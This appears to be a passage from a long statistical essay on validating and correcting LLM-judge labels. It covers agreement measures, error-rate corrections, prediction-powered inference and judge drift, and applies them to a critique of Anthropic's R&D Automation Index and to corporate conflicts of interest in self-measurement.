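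4. Measure how well the people agree with each other. Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works for more.
5. Compare the judge with the people on the final label behind the headline figure. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains why: when several decisions feed into one label, most of them can be right while the combination is wrong.
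6. Publish the errors separately for each important kind of task, user and model.

The company should keep using the human labels after the judge passes validation. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, researchers usually discard them at that point, although they are the most trustworthy data in the study and can also improve the estimate.

### Reading the agreement figures

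As Microsoft's labels showed, raw agreement can be high simply because a label is rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can replace people in finding faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of paired sentences. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of the pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a model that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority 94.5% of the time. The models found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

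Kappa exposes some of this weakness. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies. All four judges passed a threshold of 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one also passed it on kappa. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than kappa for correcting a total, because they measure missed cases and false alarms separately instead of combining them in one number.

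Human disagreement limits what any of these figures can show. Suppose every conversation has a right label, and each person independently picks it 90% of the time. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of conversations. A perfect judge would agree with one person on only 90%, and with the majority of three people on 97%. A judge that scores 90% against one rater could therefore be flawless, but one that scores 90% against the majority of three would be making mistakes. Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

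A judge can also appear to outperform people when it hasn't. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge's scores correlated better with human ratings than the human ratings did with each other. The study suggests this is because it compared the judge with the average of three people's ratings, which smooths out individual noise, but compared people with each other individually. A fair test would compare both the judge and a held-out person with the average of the remaining raters.

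Some questions have more than one defensible label. If a pupil asks about the First World War out of curiosity the night before an exam, "coursework" and "personal" are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that in such cases, the way a study collects ratings can distort the comparison between the judge and human raters. Raters could mark every label they would accept, which would separate the judge's real mistakes from close calls. The published share would still depend on how the company resolves close calls, so the company should state its rule.

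Overall figures can hide large differences between groups. In the study of humanitarian reports, one judge's kappa was 0.76 on reports by professionals but 0.47 on machine-written ones. A company whose judge mostly reads machine-written text would need to know the lower figure. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research ethics, had three people label 200 responses to each of five kinds of prompt so that such differences would show. Its two judges each agreed with the human majority on about 91% of responses overall, but agreement was lowest on prompts that hid their purpose, where people also agreed with each other least. Of the two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict for 4.5% of responses and GPT-5.5 for 0.5%. A report should include these rates, because the missing cases may be the difficult ones.

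### Correcting a yes-or-no label

When a judge sorts conversations into coursework and everything else, its observed share mixes real cases with false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge labels 30% of conversations as coursework, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The true share is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75, or 26.7%. Out of 1,000 conversations, 267 would then be coursework. The judge would correctly label 227 of those and mislabel 73 of the other 733 as coursework, for a total of 300, or 30%.

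Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to model judges and showed that the direction of the error depends on the true share. This judge's estimates are too high for anything that occurs in fewer than 40% of conversations and too low for anything more common. They also shrink differences to 75% of their true size. If coursework's share of traffic is 20 percentage points higher in one country than in another, the measured gap will be only 15 points.

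The correction is only as good as the two error rates, which the company has to estimate from human labels. If θ is the corrected share, p the observed share among n conversations, q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ true cases and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ others, then

standard error² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Suppose people labeled a random sample of 200 conversations and marked 53 as coursework. With a million conversations, the first term is negligible, and a report that ignored the judge's errors could print 30% with a margin of less than 0.1 points. The corrected estimate is more than three points lower, at 26.7%, with a margin of 5.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 21% to 33%. More transcripts wouldn't narrow that interval. Halving the margin would take about 800 human labels in total.

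Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for modest samples and a rule for dividing the labels between cases and non-cases. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In a related comparison, none of the seven judges they examined made the estimate more precise than the same number of human labels alone. Using the judge did have an advantage on an easier benchmark.

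Rare behaviors need far more labels. If people check 300 harmless conversations and find no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. That check is too small to correct an observed rate of 0.08%, since false alarms could account for all of it. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations, again with no false alarms. When the formula gives a negative share, the estimated false-alarm rate exceeds the total rate of alarms, and the company has to measure specificity better before it can publish a correction.

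A judge's error rates on one model's work may also not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarizes a judge by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Correcting for the judge's errors involves dividing by J, so a value this small magnifies any mistake in the estimates. In the biology case, using the same error rates for two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

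Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. Anthropic would therefore need to check the judge separately on Opus and Sonnet transcripts before comparing the two models' success rates, at least until it had shown that the judge performs the same on both.

### Adding a few human labels to many model labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average over all the data and add the average gap between human and model on a random sample:

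estimate = model's average on everything + average of (human − model) on the sample.

Suppose Claude rates how much decision-making users leave to it on a scale of 1 to 5, and its ratings average 3.40 over 100,000 conversations. Human raters score a random 200 of these conversations and average 3.05, while Claude averages 3.30 on the same 200. Claude's average is 0.25 higher than the human average on this sample, so subtracting 0.25 from 3.40 gives a corrected average of 3.15.

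The margin depends mainly on how much the gap varies between conversations. If its standard deviation is 0.8, the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.8/√200, or 0.11. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, using them alone gives 3.05 with a margin of 0.17, and people would have to rate about 450 conversations to match the combined estimate's margin. The method works even if the model is biased, because the sample measures the bias, but the human labels have to be right. People's estimates of unaided hours have errors too, so that sample would need recorded times like those on the JIRA tickets.

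A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's ratings by a weight λ, both in the overall average and in the gap. Setting λ = 0 removes the model's ratings, and setting λ = 1 gives the simple formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

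The same 200 human labels give different margins for the coursework example, depending on the method:

| Method | Margin around 26.7%, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.1 |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 5.8 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 4.2 |

These figures assume very large traffic and a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) confirms that both kinds of correction approach the true value as the samples grow but differ in how precise they are with the same labels.

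Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced for social science, lets the chance of human review differ between conversations. It replaces each label with

corrected label = predicted label + (R/π) × (human label − predicted label),

where R is 1 if a person labeled the conversation and 0 otherwise, and π is the known chance that a person would label it. The prediction can simply be the judge's label, or a separate model can improve on it.

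Suppose a judge flags 1,000 crises in a million conversations. People read 200 of the flagged conversations and find that 80 are false alarms. Each had a one-in-five chance of selection, so the 80 stand for 400, and the estimate falls to 600 crises. People also read 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations. If they find no missed crises, the estimate stays at 600, but a single missed crisis would count as 999 and raise the estimate to about 1,600. The method is unbiased, but when events are rare, one discovery can more than double the estimate. A quick screening step to pick out the most suspicious unflagged conversations for review would help, provided that every other conversation keeps some chance of review.

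### Errors that differ between groups

Many published findings compare groups, and a judge that is accurate overall can still distort a comparison. Ludwig and colleagues show that a difference measured with model labels equals the true difference plus the difference in the judge's average error between the groups. In the earlier example of new and experienced users, the judge overstated success by 6 points for one group and 10 for the other, which explains the entire 4-point gap. Model labels can safely replace human ones only if the judge's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares, and an overall accuracy score can't show whether they are.

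In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

In one test, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts per model, and related the labels to later stock returns. The size of the relationship, and sometimes its direction, changed with the model and prompt. They then used descriptions of US Congress bills that trained people had already sorted by topic. In repeated samples of 5,000 bills, human labels for 250 of them removed nearly all the bias, whichever model and prompt they used, and 125 labels gave similar results.

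Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem across 37 labeling tasks from published social science. One task was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use those labels to compare Conservative and Labour manifestos. The team used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses, then compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

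Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Missed differences were more common than false ones. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference and reverse 68% of the real differences. The best model in the study was GPT-4o, so current judges probably make fewer mistakes, but some tasks had high error rates even when the labels were very accurate.

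No style of prompt was reliably safe. Including examples or detailed instructions made almost no difference to the risk, although rewording a particular prompt could reverse a result. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks, so they could unintentionally settle on a wording that gives an attractive answer. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing models and prompts before seeing the results, and publishing every combination tried.

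The two studies differ on how much model labels add once human labels are available. In Ludwig and colleagues' tests, combining the two kinds of labels always gave a more precise estimate than the human sample alone. Baumann and colleagues found that corrected estimates kept false findings low but missed many real differences, and that 1,000 human labels used alone were more reliable on average. Dataset size may partly explain the difference. Many of Baumann's datasets held only a few thousand texts, so 1,000 human labels already covered much of them and the model's labels could add little. A company with a million transcripts and 200 human labels is much closer to the conditions in Ludwig and colleagues' tests.

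For some concepts, there may be no correct label even in principle. A researcher could then define "autonomy" as whatever label Claude gives in response to a certain prompt, which makes the labels correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues object that this avoids the interesting question. If 60% of prompts show autonomy rising and 40% show it falling, the researcher has learned about the prompts but very little about users.

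### When the judge changes between reports

A company usually replaces its judge when a better model becomes available, and readers can mistake the change in error rates for a change in usage. In the coursework example, suppose the new judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 26.7% of conversations are still coursework, the new judge would label 27.7% as coursework, while the old judge labeled 30%. The reported share would fall by more than two points even though students' use of Claude had not changed.

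The simplest remedy is to score the old conversations again with the new judge and publish both years on the same basis. If the company hasn't kept the old conversations, it can instead run both judges on the same current ones and publish the difference. Under either approach the new judge can still make mistakes, and the trend can be wrong if students move from short questions to long projects and the judge makes different errors on each. A fresh random sample of human labels for each report would deal with both the change of judge and the new judge's errors, because each year's totals would be corrected to the same human standard.

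Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three judges against their immediate successors on 348 descriptions of machine-learning research. A common assumption is that newer judges are harsher, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. The researchers distinguish three kinds of failure, which need different remedies:

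| What the new judge does | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores everything higher or lower | The average moves but the order stays the same | Recalibrate the scores |
| Weighs qualities differently | Items trade places | Score the old items again |
| Stops telling items apart | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

About 200 judge calls on well-chosen test items were enough to tell these failures apart. However, the items should resemble ordinary material. Gemma 4 was clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on items the researchers selected for the test, but the difference on ordinary proposals was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

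A frozen reference set can also reveal an unannounced change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge keep re-scoring a fixed set of human-labeled items, mixed in with new ones. Because the items and their labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can widen or narrow the gap between its scores and the human labels.

Checking the gap too often with an ordinary statistical test causes false alarms. When Li ran a standard 5% test after every new score, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's replacement works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of reaching twenty, however many bets she makes, so reaching twenty is good evidence of a change. The actual threshold is higher because the test checks several scores for both increases and decreases. It detected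 a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When the product's scores and the reference set both trigger an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real change in the product that coincides with one in the judge.

A reference set also goes out of date. The company can learn little from 2024 conversations about how a judge scores a six-hour coding session, so it has to add and label new items before retiring the old ones.

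### When nobody may read the transcripts

All these corrections require people to read a random sample of conversations, which privacy rules normally prevent Anthropic's researchers from doing. Egami and colleagues' guarantee fails if some conversations have no chance of human review. The judge might make most of its mistakes in those conversations, and researchers couldn't detect this from the ones they can read. A company studying its own work has less of a problem, since it can ask staff to rate what they did.

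Anthropic has partly avoided the problem by using conversations from people who agreed to share them or sent feedback. Donated and public chats such as WildChat are also a partial substitute. But consenting users may differ from everyone else, and then the choice of correction matters. Suppose a judge of success has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the true success rate is 50% among consenting users and 70% across all traffic. The judge would label 60% of the consenting users' conversations as successes, ten points too many, and 72% of all traffic. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those ten points from 72% and gives 62%. The formula that uses sensitivity and specificity gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 70%, the true rate.

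Lee and colleagues explain that the second formula still works when the groups' success rates differ, because it assumes only that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in both. That assumption can also fail. People may share a tidy coding task and keep a long conversation about an illness private, and the private one could easily be harder for the judge to score. The company can compare the groups on things it can measure without reading the conversations, such as length, topic and product. It can then give more weight to consenting users who resemble the rest, but it can't adjust for differences it doesn't record.

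Users can also label their own conversations, so nobody else has to read them. The history teacher knows whether she was at work and, by Tuesday, whether the quiz had wrong dates. Her answers would be good evidence about purpose and regret, but weaker evidence about whether Claude flattered her. Anthropic's mid-2026 survey, which compared Claude's inferences with answers from about 9,700 people, shows that asking users is practical on a large scale.

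Inviting a random sample of users is better than waiting for volunteers because the company can then count how many refuse. Suppose the judge's labels give a 72% success rate, 30% of those invited agree to a review, and the human labels for their conversations average five points below the judge's. If the company thinks human labels for the other conversations would average between 15 points below and five points above the judge's, the true success rate lies between 60% and 74%, before allowing for sampling error. Publishing that range would show readers how much of the uncertainty comes from conversations that nobody was allowed to check.

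## A worked case: Claude rating how much of Anthropic's research it leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company released days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the index as one of three measures meant to make such a slowdown possible. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company will publish the measures regularly.

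Claude found the tasks, studied how people did them, and rated its own part in them, so most of the errors covered so far could affect this number.

### From Slack messages to 26%

O\*NET is too coarse for this purpose. Its entry for computer and information research scientists lists 15 tasks, and the first, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost everything a laboratory does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed a finer list of over sixty tasks in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. It also proposed a scale from 0 to 5 for how much of each task AI automates. Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and asked for corrections.

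Anthropic adopted the scale but made its own list of tasks:

1. For each week of July, it drew a random 20% of the relevant staff.
2. A Claude agent read Slack messages and internal documents to find out what these people had worked on. This produced about 15,000 tasks.
3. Anthropic grouped them into a set of 542 and froze it, so that later measurements use the same set.
4. Claude studied how people carry out each task in the set and how much AI contributes.
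5. A separate Claude judge gave each task a level on Epoch AI's scale.

The 542 include broad headings as well as specific tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 378 at the most detailed level, or one for every 40 tasks found.

Random selection strengthens this method because it kept Anthropic from picking the teams that use Claude most. If each of the four weekly samples was drawn afresh, they would include 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the staff at least once. Common tasks would almost certainly appear, but a job that only one person does would have a 41% chance of being missed.

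The written record is a weaker basis. An agent may log every step of an experiment, while a researcher who spends an afternoon deciding the experiment isn't worth running may leave only "let's drop this". Claude would then see much more of the agent's work than of hers, and could rate AI's share too high. Other people use Claude without mentioning it, which lowers the rating. A list built from staff records could also miss work that agents do without anyone discussing it. The index reported no fully autonomous work in August, which may be correct, but this method would have trouble detecting any.

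Using a second Claude as the judge doesn't remove these errors, because the second Claude relies on what the first one gathered. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, and the outputs of two Claude runs probably are.

### The same task at level 3 and level 4

Epoch AI defines the levels roughly as follows:

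| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
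| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI's list of jobs includes watching over training runs. Suppose a new model's prediction error, which should be falling, jumps overnight. At level 3, a researcher has Claude plot the jump, then check the data the model had just received, then compare the run with an earlier one. She concludes that some of the data were corrupted, chooses a point to restart from and has Claude write the script. At level 4, she asks Claude to find out what went wrong and fix it. Claude makes the same checks, finds the corrupted data and prepares the restart, and she approves it.

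Now suppose Claude finds two likely causes, she picks one, and Claude does the rest. Two careful raters could easily disagree on the level. Claude completed most of the task from a general request, which suggests level 4, but she made the most important decision, which suggests level 3.

In all three versions, a person decided that the model was worth training. "Leads" describes who does most of a task once somebody has asked for it, so Claude could lead 26% of the work while people still make every major decision about research direction.

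The meaning of 26% also depends on how tasks are weighted. If 26 of 100 tasks are at level 4 but take only 10% of the staff's time, Claude leads 26% of the tasks and 10% of the working hours. Level-4 tasks probably take little staff time because Claude does most of the work. Weighting tasks by the hours they would take without AI would avoid this effect but would require the uncertain time estimates described earlier.

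### What agreement with staff shows

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with ratings by its staff. Claude's rating exactly matched a staff member's 59% of the time and was within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members gave exactly the same rating only 35% of the time.

This is decent evidence that Claude rates tasks much as Anthropic staff do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers had no standard procedure for deciding when a model can replace human annotators, and they propose a statistical test that needs only a modest number of human labels. But even a model that passed this test might rate tasks wrongly, because the staff's own ratings might be wrong.

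If Claude's name is on most of the code changes, for example, both the judge and the staff might conclude that it led the work, even if a researcher made all the decisions in conversation. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

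Chance could also account for much of the agreement, depending on how the ratings are spread. IT之家 reports that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. Since 26% was at level 4, more than 64% was at level 3. Suppose the split was 64% at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 10% at level 2. Two raters who assigned levels at random in those proportions would match 0.64² + 0.26² + 0.10² = 49% of the time, and exact agreement of 59% would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.20. If the staff had divided their ratings evenly among the three levels, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be nearly 0.4.

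The 97% figure is even less informative, for the same reason as the 96% in Sharma and colleagues' study. With the split above, a judge that always answered "level 3" would be within one level every time without rating any of the research as Claude-led.

The three agreement figures are also hard to reconcile. If 59% of ratings matched Claude's and 97% were within one level, 38% were exactly one level apart. If two people rated the same tasks independently and each agreed with Claude at those rates, both would match Claude, and therefore each other, about 0.59² = 35% of the time. They would also match when both were one level above Claude or both one level below, which adds at least another 7%. Pairs of staff should therefore match at least 42% of the time, but the reported figure is 35%.

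The difference could be chance if there were few ratings. The pairs might also have been people who see the work differently, such as an engineer and her manager, or they might have rated harder tasks. Or the 59% might compare Claude with the combined rating of several people, the same unfair comparison as in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. Knowing how many people rated each task and whether both figures cover the same tasks would help explain the gap.

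### Why an error of one level matters

The headline figure counts only level 4 work, so a one-level rating error can move a task into or out of it. Claude rated more than 64% of the work at level 3. If level 3 work equal to a tenth of that share had been wrongly rated level 4, the headline figure would be more than six points too high, and a reported 26% would mean a true share below 20%.

Errors in the other direction would offset some of this, but not all. Suppose 90% of the work is truly at levels 3 and 4 combined, and the judge puts a tenth of each level's work in the other. If t is the true share at level 4, then

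0.26 = 0.9t + 0.1 × (0.90 − t),

which gives t = 21%. If the judge misplaces a fifth of each, t falls to 13%. The headline is too high in both cases because there is much more level-3 work to misplace.

The published agreement rates can't rule out large errors in either direction. The table shows two invented sets of ratings for 100 tasks. In both, Claude puts 26 tasks at level 4, matches the staff exactly on 59 and is within one level on 97.

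| Invented case | Both say level 4 | Only Claude says level 4 | Only staff say level 4 | Level-4 share according to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude rates too high | 8 | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Claude rates too low | 22 | 4 | 22 | 44% |

A table of Claude's ratings against the staff's would show which case is closer to the truth. Anthropic could then correct the headline figure by treating "level 4 or not" as a yes-or-no label. It could also publish the average level, which is less sensitive to errors at one boundary. With 64% of the work at level 3, rating a tenth of that work one level too high would raise the average by only 0.06. But an average gives the step from level 1 to level 2 the same weight as the step from level 3 to level 4.

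Anthropic cautions that its judge can make errors. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the method, says outside verification of the index would need a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Even another company's model wouldn't settle cases like the one with two likely causes, because the definition allows both answers.

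### Whether a July task list suits February

Epoch AI published its scale on June 17, and Anthropic drew its task list from July, so Anthropic presumably reconstructed the February figure from old records. A reader needs to know whether Anthropic used the July list for February, which model rated the February work, and whether staff checked those ratings too.

A July list could exaggerate the change if it includes work that people took on because agents made it easy. Suppose the list has 100 equally weighted tasks, with 26 at level 4 in August. If 16 of those 26 did not exist in February, only 84 tasks can be compared fairly. Claude leads 10 of them, so the share it leads would have risen from under 1% to 12%. The list could also understate the change by omitting tasks that people did in February but had handed over so completely by July that they no longer wrote about them.

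Giving one level to a whole group of similar tasks can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that in a quarter of the groups, Claude led 45% of the individual jobs in February and 55% in August. If the judge rates each group by how people usually do the work, all these groups move from level 3 to level 4. The index would rise from 0% to 25%, although the share of all jobs that Claude led would rise only from about 11% to 14%.

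The low February figure counts in the index's favor. If 30% of the work was at level 3 that month, the judge can't have rated more than about one in thirty of those tasks too high, because a higher error rate would have pushed the headline figure above 1%. The same error rate in August would have added only about two percentage points to that month's figure. But level-3 work in August was probably closer to level 4, and so easier to misrate. Seeing the dates might also have biased the judge toward low ratings in February. Anthropic could test for this bias by removing dates and model names from the records and rating both months again with the same judge.

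A large real increase is still the most likely explanation for the change from under 1% to 26%. The estimate of its size depends on the task list and on the boundary between the two levels.

### Why OpenAI's figures don't compare

OpenAI published its own account of research acceleration on September 6, eleven days before Anthropic's. The two companies borrowed different parts of Epoch AI's work. OpenAI used Epoch AI's task groups but not its automation scale, while Anthropic used the scale with its own tasks.

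| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | Share of research and development work rated level 4 |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work |
| OpenAI | More than $600 | Daily agent use by the median researcher, at the prices OpenAI charges customers |
| OpenAI | Over half | Share of successful tasks of four to eight human hours in which a person intervened |

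Running time measures effort, not results, so it would be wrong to convert 3.1 agent days per human day into a percentage (3.1 divided by 4.1) and conclude that AI does 76% of the work at OpenAI but only 26% at Anthropic. Four agents trying the same fix for two hours each add up to a full agent day even if only one succeeds, and a person might have made the fix in twenty minutes.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's groups to sort the text its agents produced. High-level planning made up a very small part of the text, while code for research and infrastructure was the largest group in January and kept growing. These shares don't show how much of the planning AI does, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines.

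The intervention rate comes closest to Anthropic's index, since it concerns how much people steer the agents. But it can't separate level 3 from level 4, because people correct the AI at both levels. OpenAI's classifier included only tasks whose outcome it could determine, which probably favors work with clear results. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so its population may differ from Anthropic's "relevant staff".

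None of these figures measures the speed of research. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use, and notes that its researchers ran more experiments partly because they had more computing power. METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, addressed speed separately.

Both companies have since published a measure that doesn't need a model judge. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in December, after OpenAI had released its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and it doesn't show whether people or AI did the research behind an improvement.

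Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose several measures of automation, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to staff. Companies could calculate that share from their accounts, though it would also rise if chips became more expensive. To compare directly how much work AI leads, both companies would have to rate the same kinds of tasks, use the same weights and judges, and check the ratings against staff in the same way.

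## Conflicts of interest when a company measures its own product

Even if a model judge labeled every conversation correctly, the company selling the product would still choose the questions, the sample, the comparison and the release date. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided how to count the AI work in their own laboratories, and more accurate model judges would not have made the two counts comparable.

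### What a perfect judge leaves open

Suppose a company wants to publish how much time its assistant saves teachers, and its judge never makes a mistake. The company can still make the saving look larger or smaller:

| Choice | Makes the saving look larger | Makes it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How long would this lesson plan have taken by hand? | How much shorter is the teacher's working week? |
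| Sample | Teachers who use the assistant every day | All teachers with an account |
| Comparison | No AI at all | The free chatbot the teacher would otherwise use |
| Release date | Whenever the figure has risen | The same day every quarter |

All of these numbers could be accurate. Human raters who checked the judge's labels would find no errors, because the labels are correct for the question the company asked.

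Choosing among reasonable results can also produce a large error without any dishonesty. Suppose an analyst calculates the saving in five ways, and the five estimates vary independently around a true 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If she always publishes the highest, her figures will average about 42%. She may not notice that she is choosing, because she looks for a mistake in her method when she gets 22% and stops looking when she gets 41%.

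### Reasons to want a large number, and a small one

A company that sells AI to businesses wants the time savings from its product to look large, and so do its investors. Anthropic had a particular reason to care about investors in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing for what could be the biggest initial public offering in history (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

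A company also has a reason to want a measurement to be low if a high result could trigger safety measures or regulation. For example, Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. A large speedup suggests to investors that the company will stay ahead of its rivals, but it also brings the company closer to that threshold.

Incentives can conflict even within one study. Chan and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discuss experiments that compare AI working alone to mixed teams of people and AI. If the mixed teams do much better, the result could undermine a company's advertising for autonomous agents. If AI does better alone, the result could increase public fears about unemployment or loss of control.

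Anthropic's statements in the spring of 2026 fit both motives. The fourfold productivity gain from its staff survey is good advertising, and its statement that AI was "well short" of doubling its rate of progress is reassuring about risk. As explained earlier, both could be true. Knowing the motives isn't enough to tell whether either claim is wrong, or in which direction to adjust it.

### Whether sponsors' interests change findings

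Medicine has the best evidence on this question. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research. They gathered 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

Manufacturers' studies reported favorable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favorable effectiveness results, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show a difference.

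The standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias probably came from choices that those checks don't cover, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The conclusions in manufacturers' studies were also less likely to match the results. A company with an excellent model judge could have the same problem, because validating the judge tests only one part of the study.

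Readers can't use the 1.27 ratio to scale down AI companies' figures. Manufacturers may sponsor more studies of drugs that are likely to work, which would explain some of the difference between sponsored and independent results. They also nearly always want the drug to look effective, whereas AI companies' interests vary from one measure to another. Finally, Lundh and colleagues had independent studies to compare with sponsored ones, but almost no independent studies of private AI conversations exist, so nobody can yet calculate an equivalent ratio.

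In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the company's economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

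An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the team does rigorous work, including on where AI may cause disruption, and that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in a memo that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, because it puts AI into the world, should also take responsibility for the outcomes.

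WIRED's report concerns research that people say OpenAI was reluctant to publish. It does not show that any figure OpenAI published is wrong, but outsiders can't tell from the published studies whether others are missing.

### Unflattering results that companies did publish

Companies have also released findings they had obvious reasons to withhold. Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, showed that conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or actions had become more common and that users rated them highly. OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users may be suicidal or psychotic. Appel and colleagues reduced Anthropic's productivity forecast to account for Claude's failures.

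These examples show that companies sometimes publish bad news, but they give little indication of how often companies withhold it, because outsiders don't know how many results there were to publish. A reduced forecast can also still be attractive, since even one extra percentage point a year would increase US productivity growth by more than half.

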